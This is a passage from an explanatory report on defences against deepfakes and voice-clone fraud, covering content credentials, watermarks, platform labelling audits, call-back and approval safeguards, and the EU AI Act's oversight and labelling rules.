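4. It attaches the signed package, called a manifest, to the file.
5. An app that opens the file later recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If either fails, someone has altered the file or the statements.

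*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera that attaches content credentials to its photos. Adobe's software and some image generators also attach them.

A valid signature doesn't prove that content is authentic, and according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA standard was never meant to determine that. Its specifications guarantee only that an app can detect tampering with the credentials and with certain parts of the file, leaving other parts unprotected. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or prove that a recorded scene was real. For example, someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake and get a genuine credential for the resulting photo.

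A watermark is a pattern of many tiny changes that a generator makes to the picture or sound itself. People can't see or hear the changes, but software that has the pattern can check whether a file matches it more closely than chance would explain. A watermark survives compression better if it is spread across coarser features as well as fine detail. It usually holds much less information than a manifest, but it can include a pointer to a full record stored elsewhere.

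*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends using credentials and watermarks together, so that if a file's credential is stripped, software can read the watermark and use it to find the original record. It also describes fingerprints, which a service calculates from the content and stores in a database. The service can later match a lower-quality copy against the database without needing a mark in the file.

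#### What happens after uploading

Credentials are easy to lose by accident because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with OpenAI's video generator Sora. The download button kept the credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large social platforms. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, every platform removed the video's credential. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the description to find it.

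Platforms' labelling of AI content was still unreliable in 2026. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Indicator's earlier audit, *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, found that platforms had correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts.

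Some of these failures came from incompatible software rather than damaged files. The press standards body IPTC explains in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Meta's generator uses a different kind of metadata from OpenAI's and Google's. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but missed Google's, although both companies use C2PA.

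These audits tested cooperative companies and a user who didn't try to hide anything. A fraudster can remove the metadata or use a generator that never adds it. The audits counted labels, so they don't show how often watermarks survived.

#### What a missing credential proves

A missing credential proves very little while most genuine files lack one. Suppose that a share p of all items is fake, that a share r of the real items arrives with a valid credential from a camera, and that no fake has one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item without a credential is fake is:

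p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If 1% of items are fake and 5% of real items have a credential, an item without one has a 1.05% chance of being fake, almost the same as the 1% for all items. If 95% of real items have a credential, the chance rises to 17%. Even if 99% do, the chance is only about 50%.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly concludes, though without calculations, that platforms could treat missing metadata as suspicious only if nearly everyone attached metadata to real content and nearly every service preserved it.

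A missing AI label is little reassurance about a suspicious clip, because the people most determined to deceive are the least likely to leave a mark that identifies their content as AI-generated. This would be true even if platforms labelled 67% of all fakes, which would make an unlabelled item about a third as likely to be fake as an average item.

A clear label could help a tired viewer, because she doesn't have to find the flaw herself. But anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns, and a tired viewer may not click it to check. An app that verifies the signature automatically and shows the result outside the picture would be safer.

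### Call-backs, second approvals and fixed rules

Calling back on a known number is a check that doesn't depend on how good the fake is. In the 2019 fraud that used a cloned voice of a German chief executive, the British manager could have hung up and called the executive's usual number. He would probably have reached the real executive, who could have said he hadn't asked for the money. The number has to come from the company's own records, because a fraudster can supply a false one. A criminal who had taken over the executive's phone line could still defeat the check.

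The case for call-backs rests on this reasoning, because none of the experiments above measured how many frauds call-backs prevent. If employees call back only when a voice sounds suspicious, the safeguard is no better than their ability to tell cloned voices from real ones. Listeners in the study by Ivory and colleagues caught 51% of cloned voices and wrongly suspected 44% of real ones. Employees who did equally well would call back nearly half of genuine callers and miss about half of the clones.

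A company can require employees to call the requester on a known number whenever someone asks for a payment to a new account or above a set amount. This way, nobody has to notice anything about the voice. If employees followed the rule nine times out of ten, and the known number always reached the right person, the company would stop 90% of the frauds that the rule covers. A fraudster might still ask for a sum just below the limit.

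#### How people skip the step

After dozens of call-backs to genuine suppliers, a clerk at the end of a night shift might tick "confirmed by phone" without making the call. The closest evidence comes from people who supervise AI systems. Anthropic's testers rarely blocked dangerous commands late in a session, and many developers switch off permission checks. Approving a command is a different task from making a phone call, but a clerk can tick a box just as easily without thinking.

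The harm from a lapse depends on what happens by default. Suppose a reviewer lapses on a share λ of items and otherwise catches a share H of the fakes. The share of fakes that gets through is:

- λ + (1 − λ)(1 − H) if items pass unless she stops them
- (1 − λ)(1 − H) if items wait until she has checked them

If a reviewer catches 73% of fakes when she is paying attention but lapses on one item in five, 42% of the fakes get through a system that releases items unless she flags them. Only 22% get through a system that holds items until she approves them. The second system also delays more genuine items. If she wrongly flags 28% of genuine items when she is paying attention, the second system holds up 42% of them instead of 22%, although she can release many of these later.

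This safeguard works only if the clerk can't release a payment by habit. A payment system could send a one-time code to the supplier's registered contact and require the clerk to call that person to get it. If she forgot to call, the payment would stay on hold. The supplier would also need to know never to give the code to anyone else who called.

#### A second approval or a delay

A second approver helps if both people check. If two testers like Anthropic's had judged each command independently, and either could block it, they would have stopped about 25% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. After 50 prompts, they would have stopped about 10% instead of 5%. In practice, the second person might see the first approval and assume that someone has already checked. It would be better to hide the first decision and give the second person a different task, such as placing the call while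 the first examines the invoice.

A delay gives people time to make a phone call or hand the decision to someone rested, though it doesn't make a cloned voice easier to detect. A company could hold an unusual overnight payment until the day shift arrives. The delay would achieve little if the same tired employee approved the payment an hour later without any further checks.

#### Blocking the action

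The safeguard least affected by fatigue is making the system unable to carry out the harmful action. A coding agent without permission to delete the live database can't delete it, however many requests its user approves. But people may not choose such blocks. In Yan's experiment, most participants preferred being asked to having actions blocked, then approved most of the actions they hadn't requested.

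In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends building automated systems to stop or change course when they face conditions they can't handle. It warns that adding a person to an automated process is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes. As evidence of over-reliance, the EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

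Automatic controls can also do harm. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information to override it easily, and these problems contributed to two fatal crashes. A rule that blocks a bank transfer carries much less risk, but it still needs an exception for genuine emergencies. If one tired employee can use that exception alone, a fraudster will claim an emergency.

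### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for human oversight and for labelling. As of December 2026, only the labelling rules apply. The oversight rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, which can recognise people at a distance by their faces.

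The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

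The oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page will require providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, reject their output, and stop them safely. Providers will also have to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not mention fatigue, workload or working hours.

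*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause this bias. Wu and colleagues' survey also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved more actions without close review.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks should reduce the risk that the second person copies the first, but two tired people can still make the same mistake.

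#### Labelling duties now in force

Since 2 August 2026, organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes have had to disclose it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without a special tool by the time they first encounter the content. So a hidden watermark alone is not enough. The disclosure can be less prominent for obviously artistic or satirical work.

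Companies that provide AI generators must also put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. This duty began on the same date for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following the Commission's voluntary code of practice, announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

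These duties leave large gaps. They don't cover people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes, even if they share them on social media. Someone who regularly profits from deepfakes counts as a professional user, but a fraudster is unlikely to label a cloned voice. The duties fall on those who provide or use the generator, so they don't appear to cover a platform that only hosts someone else's video, although many credentials disappear on platforms.

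AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest needs a label too, unless a person has reviewed it or it has been under editorial control. The Commission says that a review must examine the substance of the text, not just its spelling or grammar. An editor who approved 50 AI-written articles without reading them would not meet that standard, but if they were published without labels, readers couldn't tell that she hadn't reviewed them.
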